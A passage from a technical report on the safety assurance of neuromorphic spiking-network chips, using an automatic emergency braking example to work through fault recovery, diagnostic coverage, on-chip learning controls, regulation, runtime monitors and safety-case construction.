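Engineers can also remove the faulty neurons and retrain the network. Putra and colleagues object that retraining requires the training data and has to be done separately for every chip, because each has different faults. In a safety-critical product, every retrained network would also need new safety evidence. Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues describe training one network for all chips with random bit flips. This avoids retraining for each chip but only prepares the network for the kinds of faults used in training.

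Large chips need a way to recover from faults while in service. If each of 4,096 cores has a 0.1 per cent chance of developing a permanent fault, the chance that at least one does is 98 per cent. The usual remedy is to move a faulty core's neurons to another core, but this fails if no other core has enough free memory. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose SpikeRelay in *Migrate Computation, Not Data*. It leaves the weights and membrane potentials on the faulty core. A healthy core reads them over the chip's network, updates the neurons and writes the new potentials back.

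Cao and colleagues simulated a chip with 1,024 cores, modelled on Loihi. With 92.2 per cent of the memory in use and half the cores faulty, SpikeRelay kept every neuron working, while the best alternative saved 22.1 per cent of the affected neurons. Switching over took at most 97 clock cycles, compared with tens of thousands or more for methods that move data. At 99.1 per cent memory use, SpikeRelay still saved every neuron when up to 40 per cent of the cores were faulty, but only about 74 per cent of the affected neurons when half were. One of the alternatives is called RescueSNN but moves neurons between cores, so the comparison does not show how the original RescueSNN would perform.

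SpikeRelay assumes that another mechanism has already detected the fault and that the faulty core's memory and router still work. It also adds work to the helping core. At a 50 per cent fault rate, the busiest core needed about 27 per cent more time, even without network congestion. In the braking example, the worst-case time step took 0.97 milliseconds, including 0.20 for the busiest core. If that core also took on a neighbour's work, the step would take 1.17 milliseconds, exceeding its one-millisecond limit even before counting the extra traffic. The maker would have to keep a spare core or lower the limit on camera events.

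### Calculating diagnostic coverage

Test generators usually report the share of listed faults that a test detects. Diagnostic coverage weights each dangerous fault by how often it occurs, and counts a detection only if it leaves the fallback enough time to take over. A test that detects 99 per cent of the listed faults can therefore still give poor diagnostic coverage, especially if the list omits faults in spike routing.

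Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues summarise fault-injection experiments in which routing faults could turn the network into a completely different one. Unprotected connections can also be a major weakness on conventional chips. When Rogenmoser and colleagues flipped 100,000 register bits in a simulation of one such chip, Trikarenos, 904 flips caused failures. The unprotected interconnect between the cores and memory received only 5 per cent of the flips but accounted for 73 per cent of the failures.

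This example uses a smaller, hypothetical chip for the braking system, with a few hundred thousand weights and a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT. An error-correcting code protects the weight memory, and run-time checks monitor the neuron logic, but the spike routing has no protection. The table covers the false-braking hazard.

| Block | Total | Dangerous before checks | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous and not caught |
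|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | 800 FIT | 300 FIT | 99% | 3 FIT |
| Neuron logic | 120 FIT | 60 FIT | 90% | 6 FIT |
| Spike routing | 80 FIT | 50 FIT | 0% | 50 FIT |
| Whole chip | 1,000 FIT | 410 FIT | 85.6% | 59 FIT |

The diagnostic coverage of the whole chip is (410 − 59) / 410 = 85.6 per cent. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 59 / 1,000 = 94.1 per cent, below the 97 per cent that ASIL C requires. The 59 FIT of uncaught faults is also almost twice the chip's budget of 30 FIT.

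Routing accounts for 8 per cent of the total failure rate but 85 per cent of the undetected dangerous faults. The next table shows the effect of improving one block at a time.

| Improvement | Dangerous and not caught | Single-point fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| Weight memory: coverage raised to 99.9% | 56.3 FIT | 94.4% |
| Neuron logic: coverage raised to 99% | 53.6 FIT | 94.6% |
| Spike routing: coverage raised to 90% | 14 FIT | 98.6% |

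Even perfect protection of the memory and neuron logic would leave 50 FIT and a metric of 95 per cent. If the protection of those two blocks stays as it is, the routing checks need to detect at least 58 per cent of dangerous routing faults to meet both limits.

Simple checks could detect routing faults. A checksum detects a corrupted routing table, and a parity bit on each spike message detects a single flipped address bit. Comparing the number of messages sent and received in each time step reveals lost spikes. The maker has to measure the checks' combined coverage by injecting routing faults while the trained network runs.

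The checks can also break, and a broken check is a latent fault. At each start, before the brake controller relies on the detector, the chip should therefore deliberately corrupt a stored test word, a spike message and a routing-table entry, and confirm that each check raises its alarm.

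## Controlling learning after deployment

Many checks for hardware faults compare a chip's current state with a stored record, such as a checksum of its weights. If the chip learns in use, its weights stop matching the record even when nothing is broken. The maker then has to distinguish useful learning from damage, and show that the changed network is still as safe as the one the assessor approved.

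### One weight update

On-chip learning rules are usually local, which means that the change in a weight depends only on activity at the two ends of that connection. The best-known rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). As Sorrentino and colleagues describe it, a connection strengthens if its input spike comes before the neuron's output spike and weakens if it comes after. In a common version, the change shrinks as the gap Δt between the two spikes grows:

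Δw = +η · e^(−Δt/τ) if the input spike comes first or in the same step

Δw = −η · e^(−Δt/τ) if the input spike comes later

Suppose η = 0.05 and τ = 10 steps, and only the latest spike from each input counts. The neuron in the first worked example has weights of 0.5 for input A and 0.4 for input B, and it fires at step 4. A last spiked one step earlier, so its weight rises by 0.045 to 0.545. B spiked at step 4, so its weight rises by 0.05 to 0.450.

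This single update is enough to invalidate a proof that the neuron never fires at step 5 when A spikes at step 1 and perhaps at step 3, and B spikes at steps 4 and 5. That property holds with the original weights. With the new weights, if A does not spike at step 3, the potential is 0.729 at step 4 and 0.583 + 0.450 = 1.033 at step 5, so the neuron fires.

Test results have the same weakness. Passing 3,000 approaches is evidence about the weights a detector had at the time. New weights can also change the share of harmless bit flips and the amount of spike traffic, and with it the worst-case delay.

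ODIN, the chip in the neutron beam test, uses a simpler rule called spike-dependent synaptic plasticity. Nijsink explains that the rule's updates depend on whether the neuron's potential has crossed a set threshold, so the chip does not have to measure the time between spikes. Because ODIN's weights have only three bits, even the smallest change moves a weight by a seventh of its range.

### Drift, forgetting and poisoning

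Nijsink also ran ODIN with learning on and off without any radiation.

| Images per run | Accuracy, learning off | Average accuracy, learning on | Largest deviation between runs, learning on | Weight bits changed by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 82.92% | 82.26% | 2.89 points | 281 of 10,240 |
| 60,000 | 82.38% | 81.37% | 2.32 points | 120 of 10,240 |

Nijsink had already trained the network on these images, so it had nothing new to adapt to, but learning still made it slightly worse. Every run gave the same result with learning off, but with learning on, results differed even between runs that used the same images in the same order. After an accident, an engineer might therefore be unable to recreate the faulty network by replaying the device's inputs.

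A learning network can also forget. Under the STDP rule above, a spike from B that arrives two steps after an output spike lowers B's weight by 0.041, so ten such spikes reduce it from 0.4 to zero. If B matters only for recognising people in wheelchairs and the car spends weeks on motorways, the detector could lose that ability while getting better at ordinary traffic. Continual learning, the subject of *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), is meant to add new knowledge without losing the old.

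Average accuracy can hide such losses. When Nijsink simulated using learning to repair radiation damage, average accuracy ended up higher with learning than without, but the network recognised the digits 6 and 9 less well.

An attacker could exploit the learning rule without touching the chip. Suppose input C responds to a flashing roadside light and has a weight of 0.1. Each time the light flashes one step before the neuron for "pedestrian" fires, C's weight rises by 0.045. After 20 repetitions the weight reaches the threshold of 1, and a flash alone makes the neuron fire. Test T4 is meant to detect this kind of hidden trigger, but the attacker creates it after the maker has finished testing.

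### From disabled learning to free learning

The simplest option is to disable learning. The maker then has to show that it stays off. On the ODIN chip, a configuration setting turns learning on, so a flipped bit could turn it on by accident. The maker can check the setting and the weight checksum regularly, and inject faults to confirm that these checks work. Leaving the learning circuits out of the chip removes the problem.

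Letting a device learn during maintenance takes more evidence. The old weights stay in use until the new ones pass the release tests, including any timing, attack and fault-injection tests whose results depend on the weights. Replaying 3,000 recorded approaches for each of the four conditions in R1 takes 32 minutes at 160 milliseconds per recording. On a mixed-signal chip that needs 300 runs per recording, it takes 160 hours.

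The maker also cannot keep retraining until a version happens to pass. A detector that fails in one approach in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 approaches. If the maker tests 20 such versions, each on new clips, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

Letting a chip keep learning within fixed bounds during use is harder to justify, because the evidence has to cover every set of weights the chip could reach. Suppose the "pedestrian" neuron has 200 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. On a clear road, ten of them spike at every step and together add 0.1 to the neuron's potential. With a leak factor of 0.8, the potential levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, which is below its firing threshold, so the neuron stays silent.

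If the chip can change only four of those weights, by at most 0.02 each, the input cannot exceed 0.18 per step and the potential cannot exceed 0.9, so the neuron will not fire in this situation whatever the chip learns. If the chip could raise all 200 weights by 0.02, the same ten inputs would add 0.3 per step and the neuron would fire every five steps. The maker therefore has to limit the total change per neuron as well as the change in each weight.

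Few situations are simple enough for such a calculation, but the maker can test the rest if the system has few adjustable weights. Four weights with five permitted values each have 625 combinations. Replaying 3,000 clips for every combination would take 83 hours on a chip with repeatable results. Twenty such weights would have 95 trillion combinations, too many to test.

A separate circuit should enforce the bounds, because the learning rule itself may be faulty or badly configured. To improve ODIN's accuracy, Nijsink raised one of the learning thresholds from 31 to 239, where the maximum is 255. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes Loihi's learning rule as a small program that runs in a learning engine in each core. The maker therefore also has to verify that program and protect it from changes.

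If a chip learns freely, its future weights depend on inputs it has not yet received. The maker would have to prove that the learning rule keeps the network safe for any input. That is unrealistic for a pedestrian detector, since even one with fixed weights is too large to prove safe. A freely learning chip is still usable if a conventional safety function, such as the laser scanner that stops a warehouse robot, meets the whole safety requirement.

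### What regulators permit

The US medical regulator, the FDA, has the most detailed rules on changes after release. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers change a device without a new application if the change follows a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that such a plan include the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

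The 2024 text covers "continuous learning", in which software updates the model automatically. StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, reports that the 2025 version does too. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency in advance. A plan may also let devices change differently at different hospitals or for different patients if it explains which local conditions call for a change. A neuromorphic heart monitor that adapts to its wearer could fall under this provision.

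The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it only with the latest version would let small losses in performance add up. If the manufacturer tolerated a loss of one percentage point per update, ten updates could lower performance by ten points. If a version fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

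The planned changes have to be specific. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer is authorised to retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, and the retrained model can predict a patient's deterioration before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan did not include it.

In all six of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change before releasing it. These examples resemble learning during maintenance, so a manufacturer whose device updates itself has little guidance beyond the general advice.

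The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. A provider could specify the changes from bounded learning in advance, but would struggle to do so for free learning.

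Article 15 also requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. STDP has a related loop inside the network, because an output spike strengthens the inputs that preceded it whether or not the spike was correct. A false detection can therefore make the next one more likely. Providers should test for this loop even where it doesn't affect the system's external inputs.

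Aviation is stricter, as the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 rules out learning in service. Because the standard is limited to supervised learning, it also rules out unlabelled STDP updates on the ground. EASA's proposed rules include unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), but they are not yet final.

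### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose a simple way to monitor a learning chip. Many chips can set a one-bit flag whenever the learning rule updates a weight. Counting the flags at regular intervals gives the weight-change ratio:

WTR = number of weights changed in the interval / total number of weights

They interpret a low, steady ratio as a sign that the model is mostly frozen. A sudden rise could indicate adaptation, a change in the input data or tampering, and the system could then restrict the model. Calculating the ratio takes little compute and doesn't require the manufacturer to disclose any weights.

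However, it does not account for how much each weight changes or what effect the change has. The table compares two changes to a detector with 10 million weights, using the "pedestrian" neuron from the bounded learning example.

| Change | Ratio | Total change in the neuron's 200 weights | Likely result on a clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million scattered weights shift by 0.01, half up and half down | 10% | about 0.2 | Potential stays near 0.5, no spikes |
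| All 200 weights of the "pedestrian" neuron rise by 0.02 | 0.002% | 4.0 | Neuron fires every five steps |

If three spikes in 20 steps count as a positive reading, the second change makes the car brake on a clear road within 60 milliseconds. Yet its ratio is only one five-thousandth of the harmless change's ratio. The total change per neuron is larger for the dangerous change, so it is a better warning sign than the ratio.

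The ratio can also fail to detect slow drift. Suppose the chip counts flags every ten seconds and a different set of 1,000 weights changes in each interval. The ratio never exceeds 0.01 per cent, but after 28 hours of driving every weight could have changed. The maker should therefore also measure how far the current weights are from the released ones.

Nijsink's measurements without radiation support the same conclusion. Learning changed fewer bits in the long runs than in the short ones, but reduced accuracy more. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the ratio, because Nijsink compared the memory only before and after each run, and that comparison misses any weight that changed and then changed back.

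The ratio also cannot reveal every change to the weights. If an attacker overwrites a weight through a debugging port, or a neutron flips one of its bits, the learning rule did not make the change, so it may not set a flag.

### Snapshots, re-verification and rollback

To measure how far a network has moved from its released version, the maker must be able to read the weights back. ODIN allows this, and Nijsink read and wrote both its weights and its neuron states through a serial interface. Kashif and colleagues describe on-chip weight changes as inherently difficult to record or freeze, but ODIN shows that this is not true of every digital chip. A programmable learning rule, on Loihi or any other learning chip, does not guarantee access to the weights in a finished product, so the maker should insist on a documented read command. On a memristor-based chip, readings are approximate and each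 rewrite wears the cells, so restoring old weights may not reproduce the old network exactly.

Reading back the weights and comparing them with the flags can also reveal faults or tampering. If a weight has changed but its flag is not set, learning is probably not the cause.

In the example car, the chip could learn while parked, using recordings from earlier drives. It would then stop learning and save a snapshot of its weights (10 megabytes for 10 million 8-bit weights). A program on another processor would reject the update if the total change in any neuron's weights exceeded the limit. The chip would then replay stored test clips with learning switched off, so that the test did not alter the weights. The program would count misses and false alarms separately for each group of road users and compare them with those of the released network and the last accepted update.

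The 50 clips in R7 are too few for this purpose. If learning made the detector fail on 1 per cent of similar clips, a random sample of 50 would include a failure only about 40 per cent of the time. With 300 clips, the chance is 95 per cent and the replay takes 48 seconds. This is a quick screening test and does not replace the release tests. The learning rule must never use these clips, or the network could learn to pass the test without improving on the road. R7 also needs a new record of expected results after each accepted update, because comparison with the old record would flag useful learning as drift.

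The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. The car should keep both the last accepted update and the original released network. If a new update fails, the car restores the last accepted one. If the maker suspects poisoning, it should restore the released network, since the attack may have begun before the last accepted update. The car also has to restore the thresholds, leak factors and learning settings, clear the membrane potentials, and read everything back to confirm it. If the chip needs a rollback during a drive, the fallback detector has to take over until the chip passes its start-up checks again.

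## Monitoring the running system and building the safety case

A fallback helps only if a monitor detects in time that the spiking detector has become unreliable. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller handles normal operation without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller handles dangerous situations, and a monitor switches between the two.

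The safe controller can do much less than the main one, which makes it easier to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two need not offer the same functions, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accepts that the safe one may perform worse. A warehouse robot's safe controller might only stop the robot.

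The monitor needs something it can check. Goodloe points out that it can check whether an aircraft has left a permitted area, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The architecture therefore suits spiking controllers better than spiking detectors. A few lines of code could keep the controllers that Gupta and colleagues tested within their safe output range, even where no proof was possible. In the braking example, a monitor can only look for signs of trouble, such as missing events or unusual membrane potentials, and there may be none when a detector with no fault misses someone in a dark coat.

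Engineers can prove that a simple monitor follows its rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) does this for robots that work beside people, with rules that permit fewer actions as the risk rises. The proof does not cover the thresholds between risk levels, so each user still has to validate them.

### Conditions for a safe takeover

The monitor has to detect the problem early. In the braking example, a car that starts braking half a second after a pedestrian steps out stops one metre short. At 50 km/h, it covers that metre in 72 milliseconds, but R3 and R4 allow the fallback 100 milliseconds to take over. If the chip fails just before it would have triggered the brake, the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h, even if the fallback has already detected them. A random hardware fault at that moment is very unlikely, but a flickering lamp behind the pedestrian could cause a flood of events just then.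 The maker should therefore cut the limit to 70 milliseconds.

The fallback also must not fail for the same reason as the main system. Identical copies share their design errors, so according to *GURU*, the established defence in nuclear plants is to use different designs. The example car's fallback has a different camera, network and processor from the main system. But both cameras look through the same windscreen and must work in the same darkness, and the two detectors may share a power supply and training data. A fallback that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians overall might miss 20 per cent at night, and the 20 per cent figure is the relevant one if darkness causes most of the alarms.

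The system also needs a safe state that it can reach. A rover on the Moon can usually stop, but a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway creates the hazard with the strictest integrity level in the example. The car's safe state is therefore to drive on with the fallback in charge and the warning lamp lit. If the fallback fails too, the car turns off automatic braking and warns the driver. A driverless car would need a way to pull over without the failed detector. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises some methods for automated driving that check that a fallback manoeuvre is possible before the car carries out its planned one.

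### A supervised spiking network on a simulated rover

Kaczmarek, in *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, tested this arrangement on a simulated Moon rover. A spiking network ran on a BrainChip Akida chip, and a supervisor ran on a separate microcontroller. In every cycle, the supervisor checked simple limits, such as a speed below 0.5 m/s, a motor current below 5 amperes and at least 2 seconds to the next predicted collision. If the network's next action would break a limit, the supervisor typically stopped the rover. It then kept control for at least 2 seconds to prevent rapid switching.

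| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| 92% of missions succeeded despite simulated radiation, sensor faults and an attack on the laser distance sensor | Measured with a real chip and a simulated rover |
| The supervisor handled every violation of the limits | Measured in the same trials |
| The rover reached a safe state in 0.35 s | Measured, but as a median |
| A check takes at most 0.48 ms in 99% of cycles | Measured on the microcontroller |
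| The supervisor's logic always leads to a safe state | Checked for all 5 of its states and 12 transitions |
| Attackers cannot reach the supervisor | Assumed, not tested |
| The limits stay suitable as conditions change | Not shown; engineers set fixed limits by hand |

Even if Kaczmarek ran 300 trials of this system without an unhandled violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent per trial. The paper's statistics fit 300 trials divided among the three systems it compares, which would raise that limit to 3 per cent. Kaczmarek also does not report how often the supervisor stepped in. The timing figure of 0.48 milliseconds is not a worst case, because at 500 cycles a second, five checks may take longer than that every second. Kaczmarek does not identify the sensor used to predict the time to collision. If it is the laser sensor, an attack that fools the network may also fool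 the supervisor.

Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, tested the network's built-in defences without a supervisor. This paper and the rover paper both report that attacks on spike timing succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time against an undefended network and 25.1 per cent against the defended one. But the rover paper gives these figures for shifts of up to 4 milliseconds, while the benchmarking paper gives them for shifts of up to 3 milliseconds. For shifts of up to 4 milliseconds, the benchmarking paper reports 88.3 and 38.6 per cent. An assessor should ask for the original data before relying on either pair of figures.

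*Edge AI in Nature* (2025) proposes a different division, with fast, insect-like reflexes in one tier and slower, more robust decisions in another. It sets explicit limits on worst-case run time, but the work is a blueprint, so these limits are design claims.

### What a monitor's errors cost

Rana, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Vmem-φ*, built a monitor that would suit the braking example. It reads membrane potentials in the spiking layers of a detector that processes event-camera recordings of driving, and compares their statistics with those from normal recordings. Alarms are based on scores averaged over 3.2-second windows. The monitor is calibrated only on normal data, so it is not limited to faults that someone anticipated.

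The table compares two alarm thresholds for a fault that blanks out patches of the image, as mud or dead pixels would. The first two rows are measurements. The rest are estimates based on the assumptions that each false alarm puts the fallback in charge for 10 seconds, and that the fallback brakes without cause once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as R2 allows. Two further assumptions are that a fleet of a million cars has 100 emergencies a year in which such a patch hides the pedestrian, and that each patch lasts an hour.

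| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal windows with a false alarm | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Windows with blank patches detected | 100% | 0.8% |
| False alarms per hour | 32 | 6 |
| Driving time with the fallback in charge | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Share of R2's allowance that the fallback uses | 88% | 16% |
| Emergencies a year without an alarm in time | 0.1 | 11 to 99 |

The range in the last row depends on whether the monitor has an independent chance of detecting a patch in each window or always misses the same patches. Neither threshold is good enough. If a real fault occurred every 1,000 hours, the lower threshold would give the driver about 32,000 false warnings for each real one, and the driver would learn to ignore the lamp. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarms to about one an hour if they were independent, but a scene that causes one false alarm may well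 cause the next.

Floods of events cut the detector's average precision from 0.341 to 0.003. The monitor may well recognise a flood within one 50-millisecond frame, even though it scored only 0.551 on single frames, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is probably low because the test appears to count every frame in a flooded recording as faulty, when the most severe flood affects at most 125 of the 1,136 frames in an average recording. A monitor that recognised every flooded frame and guessed on the rest would score about 0.55, and the same calculation reproduces the scores for the four milder floods.

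A delay of 3.2 seconds is far too long for emergency braking, because the car covers 44 metres in that time. Rana and colleagues do not intend the averaged alarm for failures that need a response within a second. Recording one frame takes 50 milliseconds, and a simplified version of the monitor needed another 11 to 19 milliseconds on four small microcontrollers, not counting the time to collect the potentials. Together these steps take almost all of the 70 milliseconds. At 20 frames a second, even one false alarm in 10,000 frames would mean about seven an hour. The rate limiter's event counter should therefore be used to detect floods, and the membrane monitor to detect slower deterioration.

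The maker has to recalibrate and retest such a monitor for each network. With another spiking detector, the monitor's score for constantly firing pixels fell from 1.00 to 0.83, and its score for swapped "brighter" and "darker" events rose from 0.57 to 0.93.

### Whether monitoring cancels the energy saving

Kaczmarek reports 45 microjoules per inference for the rover's spiking network and 8.5 millijoules for a conventional network on a desktop processor. At one inference every 2 milliseconds, these equal 0.02 and 4.25 watts. The saving would disappear if the supervisor, fallback and idle chip together drew 4.2 watts, but Kaczmarek does not report the supervisor's power. A desktop processor is also an easy baseline for a low-power chip to beat, and the 45 microjoules exclude idle power, which would add 1 millijoule per inference at 0.5 watts.

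For the braking example, suppose the spiking detector draws 0.3 watts, a conventional detector 2 watts and the monitor 0.05 watts.

| Design | Total power |
|---|---|
| One conventional detector, no monitor | 2.00 W |
| Spiking detector, monitor and conventional fallback | 2.35 W |
| Two conventional detectors and a monitor | 4.05 W |
| Spiking detector and monitor, with stopping as the fallback | 0.35 W |

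With its fallback, the spiking design uses 18 per cent more power than a single conventional detector but 42 per cent less than two, which is the fairer comparison if the car needs a fallback either way. Keeping the fallback switched off until an alarm would save most of its 2 watts, but it would then have to start up and find the pedestrian within 70 milliseconds. A robot that can safely stop needs no second detector, so it keeps most of the spiking design's power saving.

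### A safety case for the braking example

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* provides a ready-made structure for the part of the safety case about the network. It has six stages, each with a pattern of claims that the maker fills in and supports with evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a road-sign detector. AMLAS mainly addresses networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so a chip that learns in use falls outside it.

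Borg and colleagues independently applied AMLAS to SMIRK, their simulated braking system. The method requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even for very simple road conditions. One lesson relevant to R2 was that simulated training data is particularly weak on negative examples, the harmless things that a detector must not mistake for pedestrians.

| AMLAS stage | What the maker provides | Change for a spiking chip |
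|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Description of the component, system and surroundings | Small: add camera settings, time steps and reset rule |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on performance and robustness | Major: limit misses per approach and the effect of earlier input |
| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Moderate: assign whole drives to training or testing |
| 4. Training | Record of design decisions, tests of candidate networks | Small: record the conversion or surrogate gradient, and allow for the chip's rounding |
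| 5. Verification | Independent tests, and proofs where feasible | Major: test on the chip, and base proofs on its exact arithmetic |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the hardware does no harm, and monitoring | Major: test every mixed-signal chip, and control learning |

The second stage needs a major change because the published example sets only an average target. It requires correct detection of stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, but does not limit repeated misses of the same sign. In the last stage, Paterson and colleagues already have the maker repeat its tests after rounding the weights for a small device. These tests also have to cover changes in spike timing, which can occur when the network is moved to a spiking chip.

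AMLAS covers only the network, so the maker has to add evidence about the chip, the fallback and the rest of the car. The top claim could be that automatic emergency braking is acceptably safe with an attentive driver, at the speeds and in the weather and light the maker specifies. Seven narrower claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | Hazard analysis, integrity levels, time and failure budgets | Drivers can usually brake if the system does not |
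| The detector recognises pedestrians well enough | Tests for R1 and R2, with separate counts for each group of road users | The tests match the specified conditions |
| The chip runs the tested network on time | Spike-by-spike comparison, worst-case timing, R6 | The camera sends at most 66 million events a second |
| Dangerous hardware faults are rare enough | Fault injection, beam tests, a 97% single-point fault metric and at most 30 FIT uncaught | The list of faults is complete |
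| Disturbances and attacks do not cause harm | T1 to T6 | Attackers have no more access than the analysis allows |
| The fallback takes over in time | Tests for R3 to R5 with a 70 ms limit, analysis of shared causes | The fallback works in the conditions that trigger alarms |
| The network stays as tested | Disabled learning, checksum, R7 | Every update passes the release tests |

Where possible, the car should check the assumptions during use, for example by reporting when the camera exceeds its specified event rate. The claims also depend on one another, so if the maker retrains the detector, it has to review every claim except perhaps the first.

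The claim about recognising pedestrians is the hardest to support because engineers can calculate a worst-case delay but not how many kinds of pedestrian are missing from the tests.

### Automatically generated evidence

Software can produce some of the paperwork. According to the SC-NeuroCore guide, written by the tool's developer, the tool generates 8 of the 10 pieces of evidence needed for ASIL D and 10 of the 12 needed for the top level of DO-254, and writes a full report in under a tenth of a second.

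Some of the guide's errors are easy to find. By its own formula, a chip with 15 FIT has a mean time to failure of 10⁹ / 15 = 67 million hours, or about 7,600 years, but its table gives 7.6 years. The guide also lists an overflow of variable *v*, and an overflow of *v* and *u* together, as "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of faults that cause a failure. The second is not minimal, because an overflow of *v* alone causes the failure. The guide's test of the compliance table checks only that the table is not empty.

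A more basic problem is that, in the guide's examples, the tool receives neither the trained weights nor the number of neurons. It builds the fault tree from the neuron's equations and predicts reliability from the supply voltage, temperature and manufacturing process. A pedestrian detector and a gesture recogniser built from the same neuron would therefore get the same fault tree.

| Generated file | What it can support | What it cannot support |
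|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the equations and settings | These inputs have not changed | The inputs are correct |
| Stability check | The calculated potential does not grow without limit | The neuron behaves as intended |
| Fault tree | A first list of possible faults | A complete list, or the effect on braking |
| Failure-rate prediction | A rough starting estimate | The rate of dangerous failures |
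| Compliance table | An index of the evidence | Compliance with the standard |

The stability check accepts any time step shorter than twice the neuron's time constant. A step of 15 milliseconds therefore passes when the time constant is 10 milliseconds, but the leak factor is then 1 − 15/10 = −0.5 and the potential changes sign at every step, which should not happen in a leaky neuron.

### Questions for the assessor

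| Question | Answer that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|
| How often does the detector miss pedestrians, and how often does it brake for no reason? | A single accuracy figure |
| Which chip and which version of the weights produced these results? | A simulator, or an earlier version with no analysis of the changes |
| What is the longest possible delay? | An average or a 99th percentile |
| Which hardware faults did you inject? | Only faults in neurons and weights, with none in spike routing or shared settings |
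| How many false alarms does the monitor raise per hour, and how quickly does it detect each fault? | A general detection score |
| What could disable the detector and the fallback together? | "Nothing, they run on separate chips" |
| What is the safe state, and can the car always reach it? | "It stops", for a car on a motorway |
| Can the weights change after release? | "Yes, but only slightly", with no way to read them back |
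| Who checked the generated files? | "The tool reports a pass" |

A refusal applies only to the stated use, so the maker could resubmit the same detector for a system that sounds a warning but never brakes. That system could not brake by mistake, but the maker would still have to show that drivers do not brake suddenly in response to false warnings.
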